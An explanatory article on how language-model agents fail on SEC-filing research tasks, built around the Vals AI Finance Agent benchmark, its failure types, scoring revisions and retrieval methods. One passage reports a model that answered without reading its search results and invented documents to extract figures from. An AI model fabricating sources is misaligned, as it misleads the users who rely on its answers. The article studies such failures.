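# Why language-model agents fail on open-world financial questions: retrieval, grounding and evidence synthesis

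## What a financial research question asks of an agent

Public companies in the United States must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them in a free database, EDGAR. Junior financial analysts spend much of their time there, because these filings contain much of the evidence needed to judge whether a company can repay a loan and what its shares are worth. Experts at banks and hedge funds told Vals AI, a company that tests language models, that nearly all analysts do this kind of research. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) makes it into a benchmark, a standard test with known answers, with 537 questions that industry experts wrote and reviewed. Some require a single number, such as Salesforce's revenue in one quarter. Others require something closer to a judgement, such as how much Amazon could afford to spend on acquisitions. In *Finance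 Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) report that the human experts took an average of 16.8 minutes per question.

### The loop and the tools

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. It can look things up only through other software, called a harness, which does the lookup and returns the result. An agent is a model that works inside a harness and chooses its own next step until it submits an answer.

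The harness that Bigeard and colleagues built follows a pattern called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model receives the question and a list of tools. It decides what it needs next, names a tool and supplies the inputs. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads before choosing again. If a call fails because too many requests have gone out at once, the harness retries it without involving the model. If the model supplied bad inputs, the harness passes back the error message, and the model may correct the inputs or repeat the mistake.

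Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a harder successor to the original test, gives every agent the same six tools:

- The filing search looks through EDGAR by keyword, form type, company and date. It returns details about the matching filings and none of their text.
- The web search returns links with short snippets.
- The page parser downloads a web page, strips out the formatting and saves the plain text in a store, under a name that the agent picks.
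- The query tool puts a question to a saved page, or to a chosen stretch of it.
- The calculator does arithmetic.
- The price-history tool supplies past share prices.

Filings are long, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness of Bigeard and colleagues keeps the saved page out of the main conversation. Its query tool sends the page and the agent's question to the same model in a separate call, and the agent sees only the reply. An agent can therefore finish a task having seen only a model's description of the filing, not the filing itself.

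### The documents

Most questions depend on a few types of filing, which the SEC describes in its guide *Using EDGAR to Research Investments*. The 10-K is the annual report, with audited financial statements and management's discussion of the year. The 10-Q is the quarterly version, with unaudited statements. Companies file an 8-K to report a material event or other news that they must disclose, or choose to, before their next scheduled report.

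Two accounting terms come up often. A restatement is a new version of figures that a company has already published, usually because the old ones contained an error. Analysts also use the word loosely when a company recasts old figures to fit a new format. GAAP figures follow generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American rules. Non-GAAP figures include adjustments that the company chooses and explains. Netflix (2026) reported revenue growth of 16 per cent for 2025 under GAAP and 17 per cent on a non-GAAP basis that removes the effects of exchange rates and currency hedging. Both numbers are right, so anyone who asks for Netflix's growth needs to say which one they mean.

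### One question, worked through

One question Vals AI has published asks for the percentage change in the number of its own shares Netflix bought back in the fourth quarter of 2024, compared with the fourth quarter of 2023.

The expert who answered it searched EDGAR for Netflix by ticker symbol and picked out two annual reports. Netflix's *Form 10-K* (2025) covers fiscal 2024, and the company filed it on 27 January 2025. Netflix's *Form 10-K* (2024) covers fiscal 2023, and the company filed it on 26 January 2024. The fourth-quarter figures are in the annual reports because American companies file no 10-Q for that quarter. Both reports are needed because the repurchase table in each covers only the last quarter of its own year.

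That table, headed "Company Purchases of Equity Securities", has a row for each month and columns for the number of shares bought, the average price, the number bought under a public buyback programme and the dollars still available for further purchases. The expert needed the share counts.

| Month | Shares repurchased, 2023 | Shares repurchased, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| October | 287,360 | 519,883 |
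| November | 2,708,477 | 457,732 |
| December | 2,481,771 | 188,212 |
| Fourth quarter | 5,477,608 | 1,165,827 |

The last step is to divide the change by the starting figure: (1,165,827 − 5,477,608) ÷ 5,477,608 = −0.787, a fall of 79 per cent.

An agent can take much the same route. Vals AI shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, using the filing search, then the page parser, then the query tool. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed roughly the same path and recovered from a failed tool call.

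### Four ways to get it wrong

A *retrieval* failure occurs when the document or passage containing the needed fact never reaches the agent. For example, the agent might never open the 10-K for fiscal 2023, or might open it but query a passage without the repurchase table. Even if the agent makes no mistakes after that, its answer will be wrong or, at best, a lucky guess.

An answer is *grounded* when the sources the agent read support each statement in it. Grounding fails when the agent has the right table but reports December's 188,212 shares as the total for the quarter. It also fails when the agent has read nothing. Bigeard and colleagues observed LLaMA 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, running searches and then answering without properly opening the results. It also invented documents and tried to extract information from them. By this definition, a correct number that comes from the model's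 training is also ungrounded, because the agent has read no source that someone could check it against.

In a *synthesis* failure, the agent has the right facts but combines or interprets them wrongly. Dividing the Netflix change by the 2024 total instead of the 2023 total gives a "fall" of 370 per cent, which is easy to catch because it is impossible. Vals AI publishes an example answer to the same question that shows a subtler failure. The model got both totals right, calculated a decline of 78.72 per cent and cited both filings, but it added an unrequested explanation that the decline came largely from Netflix's higher share price.

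The numbers in the model's answer are all correct, but they contradict the conclusion an investor might remember. Multiplying each month's shares by the average price shows that Netflix spent about $2.5 billion on repurchases in the last quarter of 2023 and about $0.9 billion a year later. Had it spent $2.5 billion again at the higher prices, it would have bought about 3.2 million shares, 42 per cent fewer than a year earlier. The bigger reason for the drop is that Netflix spent far less.

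A *workflow* failure is a bad choice about what to do next, when to go back or when to stop. In the tests by Bigeard and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 24.8 tool calls per question, the most of any model, and often repeated the same failing call. An agent can also stop too soon, such as by submitting an answer after reading only one of the two Netflix filings, or fail to answer at all. In the newer test, Vals AI allows two hours per task and gives a zero to any agent that has not submitted an answer by then.

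These categories overlap. An agent that stops after one filing has made a workflow error that causes a retrieval failure. A figure from the wrong year is the most natural example of a case that is hard to classify.

Netflix's *Form 10-K* (2026), filed on 23 January 2026, covers fiscal 2025 and has the same repurchase table under the same heading, with a total of 18,882,245 shares. An agent that picks this filing because it is the newest, mistakes the total for the 2024 figure and compares it with the correct figure for 2023 will report a rise of 245 per cent instead of a fall of 79 per cent. One reviewer could call this a retrieval failure because the agent did not find the right filing, while another could call it a grounding failure because the agent cites a real table that does not support a statement about 2024.

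A reviewer can usually tell a retrieval failure from a grounding failure by reading the trace, the stored record of the agent's tool calls and their results. If the agent never opened the fiscal 2024 filing, the failure is better labeled retrieval. If it opened both filings and copied from the wrong one, the failure is in grounding. A reviewer who sees only the final answer cannot tell the two apart, which matters because better search helps only with retrieval failures.

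The 2026 filing can also mislead an agent. Netflix split its stock ten for one in November 2025, and the table counts all purchases in post-split shares, even those made in October before the split. Someone comparing the fourth quarter of 2025 with that of 2024 can open the right filings, copy the right totals and still calculate a rise of about 1,520 per cent. After adjusting for the split, the rise is 62 per cent. This is an error of synthesis, and to avoid it the agent has to notice a paragraph about the split a little above the table.

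### What "open-world" adds

Older tests of financial question answering left out most of these traps. FinQA and TAT-QA, two datasets that Bigeard and colleagues contrast with their own, supply the relevant text and tables from a financial report and test whether a model can reason over them. In that format, the Netflix question would come with both repurchase tables, and the model would only have to do one subtraction and one division.

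An open-world question comes without its evidence. The agent has to find it among sources that change, may be incomplete and sometimes disagree, and must decide for itself when it has found enough. It also needs to know what date to assume. Bigeard and colleagues put the current date in the instructions because models otherwise guessed it, sometimes incorrectly. When Vals AI revised the original test at the start of 2026, it replaced many phrases such as "current year" with fixed dates and kept an instruction to answer as if the day were 7 April 2025. Companies have continued to file reports on EDGAR since then, so an agent that opened the latest annual report, as an analyst normally would, would find the wrong Netflix table.

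The Netflix question is also easy. It names the company, the quarters and the measure, and the answer takes two lookups and one sum. The questions in Vals AI's newer test are written for a second- or third-year investment-banking analyst. They draw on several filings, often depend on a detail in a footnote, and assume unstated industry conventions. One asks whether the fashion company Ralph Lauren could justify buying its rival Capri in a distressed sale, given certain assumptions about savings, margins and price. An agent has more chances to pick the wrong document or period when it needs more sources, and any mistake carries through the calculations that follow.

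In *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Gharzeddine and Saab (2026) tested four workflows on questions from the original benchmark, and each had a success rate of only 10 to 15 per cent. They suggest that retrieval, grounding and evidence synthesis limited the agents more than the workflow did, and they doubt that a better procedure for planning, checking and going back would fix the failures.

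The experiment does not fully support this suggestion. Showing that a new workflow helps little does not identify which other step is at fault, and a weak model or a tight limit on tool calls might produce the same low scores. Gharzeddine and Saab warn against treating their result as proof that retrieval and grounding are the main causes of failure in all financial work. A more direct test would give an agent the two correct Netflix filings and check whether it still gets the answer wrong.

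## How often agents succeed, and what the scores mean

The 10 to 15 per cent that Gharzeddine and Saab measured is low for this benchmark. The best agent scored 48 per cent when the original test came out in 2025, and by June 2026 the best score on a repaired version was 64 per cent. The best score on a harder successor reached 69 per cent in November. These scores are not a continuous measure of progress, because Vals AI changed both the questions and the grading. The 69 per cent score also does not mean that 69 of every 100 answers were right.

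### The original 537 questions

Bigeard and colleagues worked with seven experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms to divide analysts' work into nine categories. The experts wrote the questions, and a second expert checked each one. The team corrected or removed any with errors. The experts focused on documents from 2024 onwards, which most models of the time had not seen in training.

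Just over half the questions are in three categories rated easy: looking up a number (102 questions), finding or summarising text (97) and simple calculation (83). The medium categories are retrieval from several documents (29), adjusted earnings figures (43) and comparisons between a company's results and its own forecasts (69). The hard categories are trends within a company (33), financial modelling (47) and market analysis, which often compares several companies (34).

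To grade the answers, the team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, break each expert's answer into separate checks, then reviewed the checks by hand. One question was how gross profit per unit changed at Carvana, a used-car retailer, between 2019 and 2024. The expert's answer became five checks: the figure for 2019 ($2,852), the figure for 2024 ($7,196), the annual growth rate (20.3 per cent) and two reasons for the increase. Another language model judged whether the agent's answer included each of these and whether it contradicted the expert's. An answer had to pass every check to count as correct.

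Agents had to list their sources, but nobody graded the lists. The benchmark measures whether an answer matches the expert's, not whether it is grounded, so an agent could get full marks for a correct number memorized in training, even if it cited an irrelevant filing.

OpenAI's o3 came first, with 46.8 per cent when each category has equal weight. If each question counts equally, o3 rises to 51.4 per cent but falls behind a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gets 52.0 per cent, because the easy categories contain more questions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported 48.3 per cent for o3 at the launch. The figures probably differ because the paper covers all 537 questions, while the public leaderboard covers only the 337 that Vals AI keeps private. The Decoder also reported that ten of the 22 models scored zero on trends, where the best model scored 28.6 per cent.

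Bigeard and colleagues compare agents with people only on time and cost. An expert took 16.8 minutes and cost $25.66, at about $91 an hour, while o3 took 3.1 minutes and cost $3.79. They give no accuracy score for the experts, whose answers became the answer key. A different analyst taking the same test would presumably lose some marks too, and unless we know how many, it is hard to say how far any agent falls short of a junior analyst.

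### How the test changed

| Version | Date | Best model | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | At launch, 2025 | o3 | 48.3% |
| v1.1 | 4 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% |
| v2 | mid-2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.86% |
| v2 | 29 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% |
| v2.1 | 19 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% |

For version 1.1, Vals AI had finance experts at another company, AfterQuery, check the questions again. It also changed the search tool, rewrote the agents' instructions and installed a newer judge, which now marked every answer three times and kept the most common verdict. GPT-4o had scored 20.0 per cent in the original paper but scored only 8.06 per cent on v1.1. One version of DeepSeek V3.2 scored zero, while its successor, DeepSeek V4, scored 60.39 per cent. The zero looks more like a problem with the harness than a lack of financial knowledge. One possible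 cause is the new requirement that agents submit their answers through a tool.

Version 2 came out on 12 May 2026, according to Vals AI's *News* (2026). It has 927 questions, and the published scores come from a private test set of 450 of them. Answers have less room for rounding and are expected to include points that a skilled analyst would add without being asked. Claude Opus 4.7, which led on version 1.1, fell 13 points to 51.51 per cent, even though only the new version gives credit for incomplete answers.

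The rise from 57.86 to 65.40 per cent on v2 is the best evidence in the table that agents improved, since both scores come from the same version of the test. The best score is another four points higher on v2.1, but changes to the test could account for all of that rise. Of the 38 highest-ranked models on Vals AI's new leaderboard, 24 also have a score on v2, and 23 of those did better on v2.1, typically by about seven points. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 58.59 to 67.85 per cent, while Gemini 4 Argon, which had been almost seven points ahead of it, gained only two and is now just behind. The test must have become easier, fairer or more lenient in some way.

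Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), which combines results from several professions, adopted v2.1 in October. On 25 November, it still ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on this test.

### Partial credit and perfect answers

In v2, each question has a list of weighted checks. Some are dealbreakers, meaning facts or numbers without which the answer is useless, and an answer that fails any of these scores zero. Any other answer gets a partial-credit score equal to the weighted share of the checks it passes. Vals AI also reports an all-pass score, which counts only the answers that pass every check.

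Suppose the Netflix question had three checks, with invented weights. The 79 per cent fall is a dealbreaker with a weight of three, and the two quarterly totals have a weight of one each. An answer with the right percentage and one wrong total would score 80 per cent under partial credit and zero under all-pass. An answer with both totals right but the wrong percentage would score zero under both.

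The main score on v2, labelled "accuracy", gives partial credit. The v2.1 leaderboard uses the same label, so its 69.47 per cent most likely includes partial credit too.

Most of a partial-credit score can come from perfect answers. AllMind AI's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a vendor's guide to these tests, lists the leading model on 19 August 2026 at 60.60 per cent for partial credit and 50.88 per cent for all-pass, the share of answers that were perfect. The model therefore earned 9.72 points from imperfect answers. If the answers that earned partial credit averaged three-quarters of the marks, they made up 13 per cent of all answers, and 36 per cent scored zero. If they averaged half the marks, they made up 19 per cent, and 30 per cent scored zero.

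About half of this agent's answers were perfect and about a third earned nothing, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean that each answer was 60 per cent right. The best all-pass score on v2 had risen to 55.79 per cent by the end of October. If the gap of roughly ten points carried over to v2.1, Claude Fable 5.2 would get about 60 per cent of its answers entirely right.

An answer that scores zero can still be useful. Vals AI describes how GPT 5.4 Nano, a small model, attempted a discounted cash flow valuation, which estimates a company's value from the cash it should produce in future. After 34 turns, its numbers were close to the expected ones, but not close enough to earn the marks. An analyst might still have found the draft worth correcting.

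### Strong on filings, weak on deals and models

The nine categories of v2 are closer to how analysts divide their own work. The best score in each category on 29 October 2026 was as follows.

| Category | Typical task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Compare results with earlier forecasts | 84.8% |
| General qualitative | Summarise and compare the text of filings | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | Calculate growth rates and ratios | 81.8% |
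| Market analysis | Relate share-price moves to news | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | Track changes in how a company reports | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | Reconcile GAAP and non-GAAP figures | 60.5% |
| Comparables | Value a company against its listed peers | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Work out the prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Build a valuation or merger model | 34.5% |

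Five different models hold these places, so no single agent is this good across the board.

Agents do well when the filing states the answer or supplies the inputs for a short calculation, but much worse when they have to make figures from different companies comparable. To compare takeovers, analysts usually divide the price of the whole business, including its debts, by its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). For an oil and gas company, they may first have to add exploration costs back to earnings. The question may not mention this adjustment, so an agent can copy every number correctly and still get the wrong ratio because it has not learned the convention or fails to apply it.

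Progress in the weak categories has been uneven. The best score on precedents rose from 36.4 per cent in August, by AllMind AI's account, to 49.8 per cent ten weeks later. The best score on financial modelling stayed at 34.5 per cent. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 still held that score in October, although newer models had overtaken it on the test as a whole.

Modelling questions involve long chains of calculation, so small differences early on can push the final number outside the permitted range. This may explain part of the gap between this result and a separate test in the Vals AI index, where several language models score above 75 per cent at building complex financial models in Excel. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the Excel scores suggest that some current language models can build financial models.

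### Did Centene owe a rebate?

All these scores depend on the answer key, which can be hard to write. For example, in one question that Vals AI has published, the agent must say whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay its policyholders a rebate in fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2020 and, if not, in which year it came closer.

The share of premiums that an American health insurer spends on medical care is called its medical loss ratio. The required minimum is 80 per cent for individual and small-group plans and 85 per cent for large-group, Medicaid and Medicare plans. Insurers that fall short must pay back the difference.

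The answer on Vals AI's page divides Centene's medical costs by its premium revenue. The result is 91.9 per cent for 2025 ($157.7 billion out of $171.6 billion) and 86.2 per cent for 2020 ($86.3 billion out of $100.1 billion). Both are above 85 per cent, so the answer concludes that the company as a whole owed no rebate and came closer to owing one in 2020. The answer passed every check and scored 100.

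But insurers have to meet the minimum separately for each state, legal entity and type of plan, so a profitable plan in one state can owe a rebate regardless of the company's average. The answer includes this caveat in a note. Centene had in fact recorded liabilities for such rebates of $294 million at the end of 2025 and $238 million at the end of 2020.

The question therefore has two defensible answers, "no" for the company as a whole and "yes" for some of its plans. The full score shows that a company-wide "no" counts as correct under the answer key. An agent that answered "yes" and pointed to the liabilities might well lose marks, even though it had read the filings correctly.

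An agent that answered "yes" would have the better case on the question as written, because Centene expected to pay rebates for both years, and a company-wide average cannot show otherwise. A credit analyst who relied on a bare "no" would overlook a debt of several hundred million dollars. The company-wide reading does have some support, since the words "If not, was the company closer" suggest that the expert had that comparison in mind, and many analysts would recognise it. A year-end liability is also an estimate of what the company will owe, which is not quite the same as a payment it had to make that year.

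Even the company-wide ratio depends on whether the agent includes Centene's service revenue in the total. Including it lowers the 2020 ratio to 83.1 per cent, below the 85 per cent minimum. The answer rightly leaves it out, because Centene's own definition of the ratio does. Another agent could include it and reach the opposite conclusion using correct figures from the same income statement.

Vals AI wants each v2 question to have one unambiguous answer and to depend on industry knowledge that the question does not state. These aims are in tension, because an unstated convention settles the answer only if every competent analyst would apply the same one. Expert review does not remove the problem. A second expert and the researchers had already reviewed the questions that AfterQuery's experts checked for v1.1.

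### Models as judges

On v2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each grade every answer. Using three judges reduces the effect of one judge's mistakes, but it doesn't correct errors in the answer key, because all three compare the answer with the same list of checks.

Judges can mark a correct answer wrong or accept a flawed one. Bigeard and colleagues worried most about the first mistake, which they considered more common. The Netflix answer discussed earlier is an example of the second. Vals AI shows it with full marks, even though its explanation of the fall in repurchases is misleading. The expert's answer contained only the two totals and the percentage, so the explanation did not contradict it.

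Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) warn that untested model judges in finance may reward long or confident answers, or answers that imitate the rubric's wording. They are writing about investment arguments, whose outcomes are not yet known. A judge with an answer key has less freedom, but length could still help an agent, because an answer that covers more is more likely to include whatever the checks require. The Centene answer that scored 100 runs to several pages and covers the company-wide ratio, the plan-level liabilities and an alternative calculation.

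The rankings give little sign that judges favour models from their own company, which would also be a problem. OpenAI's models do rather badly, even though one of the three judges is from OpenAI.

### Why so many models score about the same

The top fifteen models on v2.1 score between 65.0 and 69.5 per cent, but their prices vary much more widely. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.85 per cent at $8.91 a question, while Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 67.54 per cent at 18 cents. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, ranks 27th with 60.75 per cent at $7.98 a question.

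Some of the differences between the top scores may be luck. In a leaderboard that QVeris, a software vendor, reproduced, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on v2 has a margin of 0.23 points, which covers only how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions three times. The luck of which 450 questions are in the test adds an uncertainty of about two points either way, similar to the 2.2 points that the original paper gave for o3. The ranking is somewhat more reliable than this suggests because the models all answer the same questions, but a one-point lead is still weak grounds for choosing a model.

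The shared tools, unlike luck, could explain why the scores cluster well below 100 per cent. Every agent in the test uses the same search and page parser, and no model can read a document that these fail to deliver. But in the precedents category, better models raised the score from 36 to 50 per cent with the same tools, so there, at least, the tools were not holding the earlier models back.

Faulty or disputed answer keys would also produce a plateau in the top scores. If the key were wrong on one question in ten, an agent that made no mistakes would score about 90 per cent, and all the good agents would lose marks on the same questions. Corrections to the key might be why so many unchanged models scored higher on v2.1, though better tools or more lenient grading would have had the same effect. Bad keys cannot plausibly account for the whole shortfall, because nearly a third of the questions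 would need to have them, even after several rounds of expert review.

That leaves weaknesses the models share, and the category scores are the best evidence for them. Models from different companies learn from much the same public text, which contains many annual reports and probably far fewer worked examples of how a bank adjusts the figures in a takeover. This explains the low scores on comparables and precedents more convincingly than it explains the marks lost on simple retrieval. The explanation is incomplete, because the categories that rely most on unwritten conventions are also those where experts are most likely to disagree about the answer key.

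GPT-6.2 Astra's low rank does not seem to reflect a general weakness in finance. It ranks eighth in the overall Vals AI index and is within two points of Claude Fable 5.2 on the Excel test. Inkling 2 Small shows the reverse pattern, ranking sixth here but 26th in the index. All five OpenAI models among the top 38 on v2.1 score between 57 and 62 per cent, which suggests a shared behaviour. For example, they may stop searching sooner or leave out unrequested details that the rubric rewards, but neither can be identified from an average score.

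Results for individual questions would help to separate these explanations. If the top fifteen models all fail the same questions, an expert could answer those questions again without seeing the answer key, and any disagreement would suggest an error in the key. If the expert agrees with the key, reading the agents' traces would show whether they retrieved the documents they needed. If the models fail different questions, they don't share a common limit, and a second agent could catch some of the first one's mistakes.

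## Finding the right document, company and period

To answer the Netflix question, the expert had to choose a company, a type of filing, a year and a table, and then decide that two filings were enough. An agent makes the same choices in roughly the same order. A wrong choice is easy to miss because the documents it leads to are genuine and the later steps can look sensible.

### From a name to a filer

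People refer to companies by brand, abbreviation or ticker symbol, but EDGAR organises filings by legal entity and gives each entity a number, the Central Index Key. Facebook kept its number when it became Meta, whereas Google's older reports have a different number from those of Alphabet, the parent company created in 2015. An agent that looks only under Alphabet will therefore find no annual report for 2012. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (Choe, Kim and Jung, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite each question before searching, because tickers and service names such as Google or Facebook can make the search less accurate.

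When a question compares two companies, a model can also attribute one company's results to the other. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark based on SEC filings, includes a case in which a model comparing Houston with Cadiz credited Cadiz with Houston's improved liquidity, although Cadiz's cash position had worsened. The company name at the top of each document in the trace shows whether the agent opened a Cadiz filing.

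### The right type of filing

*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) explains that a 10-K consists of numbered sections called Items, such as Item 1A on risk factors, plus attached exhibits. The exhibits are separate documents, so an agent can search the main document of the correct 10-K thoroughly and still miss the list of the company's subsidiaries, which is in Exhibit 21. Directors and executives report their share dealings separately from the 10-K, on Forms 3, 4 and 5.

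Companies correct or complete an annual report by filing an amendment, the 10-K/A. Some amendments replace the financial statements, while others only add a missing part, such as details of executive pay. An agent that always takes the newest version may open a document with no financial statements, and one that ignores amendments may quote figures that the company has since corrected. The form type and file name in the trace show which version the agent read.

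Sometimes the agent requests the right section but its software returns the wrong text. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a system that found sections by searching for their headings. Each heading in a 10-K appears first in the table of contents, so a request for NVIDIA's risk factors matched that entry and returned only 40 characters. After a fix, the same request returned 114,916. A very short result in a trace is a good reason to suspect this kind of fault.

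### Which year is fiscal 2024?

A company's fiscal year may not match the calendar year, and companies name their fiscal years differently. Walmart names a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, while Home Depot uses the year in which it begins.

| Approximate months | Walmart's label | Home Depot's label |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to January 2024 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2023 |
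| February 2024 to January 2025 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2024 |

Suppose an analyst asks whether Walmart or Home Depot grew faster in fiscal 2024. An agent that matches the "fiscal 2024" labels will compare the Walmart year that ended in January 2024 with a Home Depot year that ended about twelve months later. Both growth rates will be correct, but the difference between them may only reflect a change in consumer spending from one year to the next. The agent should compare Walmart's fiscal 2025 with Home Depot's fiscal 2024.

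Confusion about periods can cause most of an agent's errors once it has good tools. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) tested agents on 500 questions with single-number answers. Their best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, made 46 mistakes, 29 of which (63 per cent) came from confusion about periods. Agents using this model answered about 96 per cent of questions correctly when the company's financial year ended in December, but only 65 per cent for companies outside the United States whose financial year ended in March. The latter group had only 17 questions.

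Many of these mistakes arose from how one database labels fiscal years. Daloopa, which employs Kim and Huang, sells the database and labels each fiscal year by the calendar year in which it starts. For a question about the year that ended in March 2023, the agent asked for "2023FY", but the database listed that year as "2022FY". Kim and Huang blame the undocumented convention rather than the model's reasoning. The 63 per cent figure may therefore be too high for agents that read the filings themselves, since the cover of a 10-K gives the date the fiscal year ended.

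Agents also confuse fiscal quarters with calendar quarters. Smith & Wesson's fiscal year ends in April, so its fourth quarter of fiscal 2015 ran from February to April 2015, but agents looked for data from October to December. Kim and Huang equate the fiscal quarter with January to March, which is a month too early.

A company's forecast has an issue date and a period it covers. In March 2021, the software company Domo forecast revenue of at least $56.5 million for its next quarter. An agent asked for that forecast searched by the quarter the forecast covered and returned $60 million, a figure from a later announcement.

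Recent events can also displace older ones in an agent's answer. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about how export controls affected NVIDIA's business in China in fiscal 2025. The first answer included restrictions on the company's H20 chip imposed after that year ended. To catch a period error in a trace, a reviewer should compare each filing's period-end date with the months the question refers to. The filing date is a poor guide because a report on 2024 usually comes out in 2025.

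### The passage within the filing

The 1,200 filings in *Rethinking Retrieval* (2025) average 73,175 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 55,000 words. The risk-factor section of a 10-K alone averages about 117,000 characters, according to *Beyond Similarity Search*, and the longest exceeds a million. Many systems therefore cut filings into passages and rank them by how well they match the question.

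Keyword search, often with a formula called BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and matches in long passages count for less. Rare words count for more, because a word's weight is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of all passages to those containing the word. A word that occurs in every passage therefore adds almost nothing.

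Embedding search is designed to match texts by meaning. A neural network turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers (384 per list in the *FinVeriQA* system), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each passage's score is usually the cosine of the angle between its list and the question's, with the lists treated as arrows in space. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Embedding search can therefore match "buyback" with "repurchase", which keyword search would miss.

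Both methods struggle with filings because so much of the wording repeats. Netflix's annual reports each have a repurchase table under the same heading, so the words "Netflix", "shares" and "repurchased" don't distinguish one year's report from another. The year helps a little, but a report for 2025 also mentions 2024 many times. Embedding search has much the same problem, because changing a date and a few figures hardly changes the embedding. Filings from different companies can also look alike. Choe and colleagues show tables from the 2023 annual reports of Amazon, Meta and Walmart that have nearly the same titles and rows.

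Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, found that 63.2 per cent of the facts in 10-Ks from six technology companies also appeared in another passage, compared with 1.4 per cent in a sample of Wikipedia. They used a language model to write questions that needed between one and four facts, and checked whether an embedding search returned all the needed facts in its top ten passages. For questions about the filings, the search succeeded on 90.1 per cent of those that needed one fact and 8.5 per cent of those that needed four. On Wikipedia, it succeeded on 66.4 per cent of the four-fact questions.

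If a search had an independent 90.1 per cent chance of finding each fact, it would find all four about 66 per cent of the time. The actual result was much lower, which fits Cho and Lee's explanation that near-copies of one fact fill the top ten places and push out the others. Strict marking cannot be the reason, because they accepted any passage that contained the right fact. However, their test allowed only one search per question, and an agent could search for the four facts one at a time.

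FinanceBench, an early test of language models on SEC filings, helps show where in the process a search fails. It was released in 2023 and has more than 10,000 question-answer pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, got mixed results that varied with how it received the text, according to *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025).

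*Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026) tested several search methods on 150 of these questions and looked at the top five passages.

| Search method | Questions for which it found the right filing | Average share of the right pages found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 32% | 7% |
| Embedding | 88% | 34% |
| Both combined | 61% | 23% |

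Embedding search usually found the right filing but missed many of the relevant pages. When Kobeissi and Langlais restricted the search to the correct filing, it found only 60 per cent of the right pages. Choe and colleagues used embedding search on a much larger collection of 145,897 filings and found about 35 per cent of the right pages.

Keyword search did much better in Cho and Lee's test, trailing a leading commercial embedding model by only seven points at finding all the evidence. One likely reason is that a language model wrote the questions from the filings and reused their vocabulary, whereas analysts often phrase things differently.

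These rates do not carry over directly to the agents in Vals AI's tests, which can filter filings by company and date and query long passages of text. Those agents still have to choose the right passage. When they choose badly, the trace shows that they found the correct filing but their queries returned nothing useful. A correct answer does not prove that the search worked, because GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 42 per cent of Cho and Lee's finance questions without seeing any documents.

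### When to stop searching

Choe and colleagues give an example of a question that needed more than one search. It asked how much Adobe's operating income changed between fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2016. Their system's first search found the 2015 figure, $903 million. The system then checked whether it had enough evidence, found that the 2016 figure was missing and searched again, which produced $1,494 million. Those figures imply a rise of 65 per cent, but the paper gives 46 per cent as both the system's answer and the correct one.

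The 2016 report alone would have been enough, because its income statement also includes the 2015 figures. But the Netflix question needs two reports. An agent can judge whether to stop searching only if it knows what a document normally contains.

Agents can also search for too long. When Kim and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 only web search, it often found relevant information but then either kept searching until time ran out or declined to answer. By their count, it gave up 55 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The difference was partly due to the tools, since Claude's web search returned only snippets while Google's could open whole pages. Refusing to rely on a snippet may not be a fault in financial work, though it earns no credit on a benchmark.

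An agent has stopped too soon if its trace goes straight from a page of search results to an answer, or if one of the required figures never appears. It has searched too long if it keeps searching after the right figure appears. A long search is also a sign that the answer may be wrong. In Kim and Huang's tests with the database, Claude Opus averaged 3.5 database calls for correct answers and 5.5 for wrong ones. They attribute this to harder questions, on which the first search was more likely to miss, so limiting the number of searches would probably not improve accuracy.

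### Three kinds of search

*FINSEARCHCOMP* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people on 635 questions, 337 about global markets and 298 about Greater China. Seventy finance experts wrote and checked the questions. At least one other expert had to solve each question without seeing the answer, and a senior expert settled any disagreement. A separate group of 50 experts then took the test with search tools. The table shows their scores on the global questions beside those of the best product, the web version of xAI's Grok 4.

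| Task | Example | Grok 4 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sensitive data | IBM's latest closing price | 87.3% | 100.0% |
| Historical lookup | Starbucks's total assets on 27 September 2020 | 68.1% | 73.3% |
| Complex investigation | The month with the S&P 500's largest gain from January 2010 to April 2025 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

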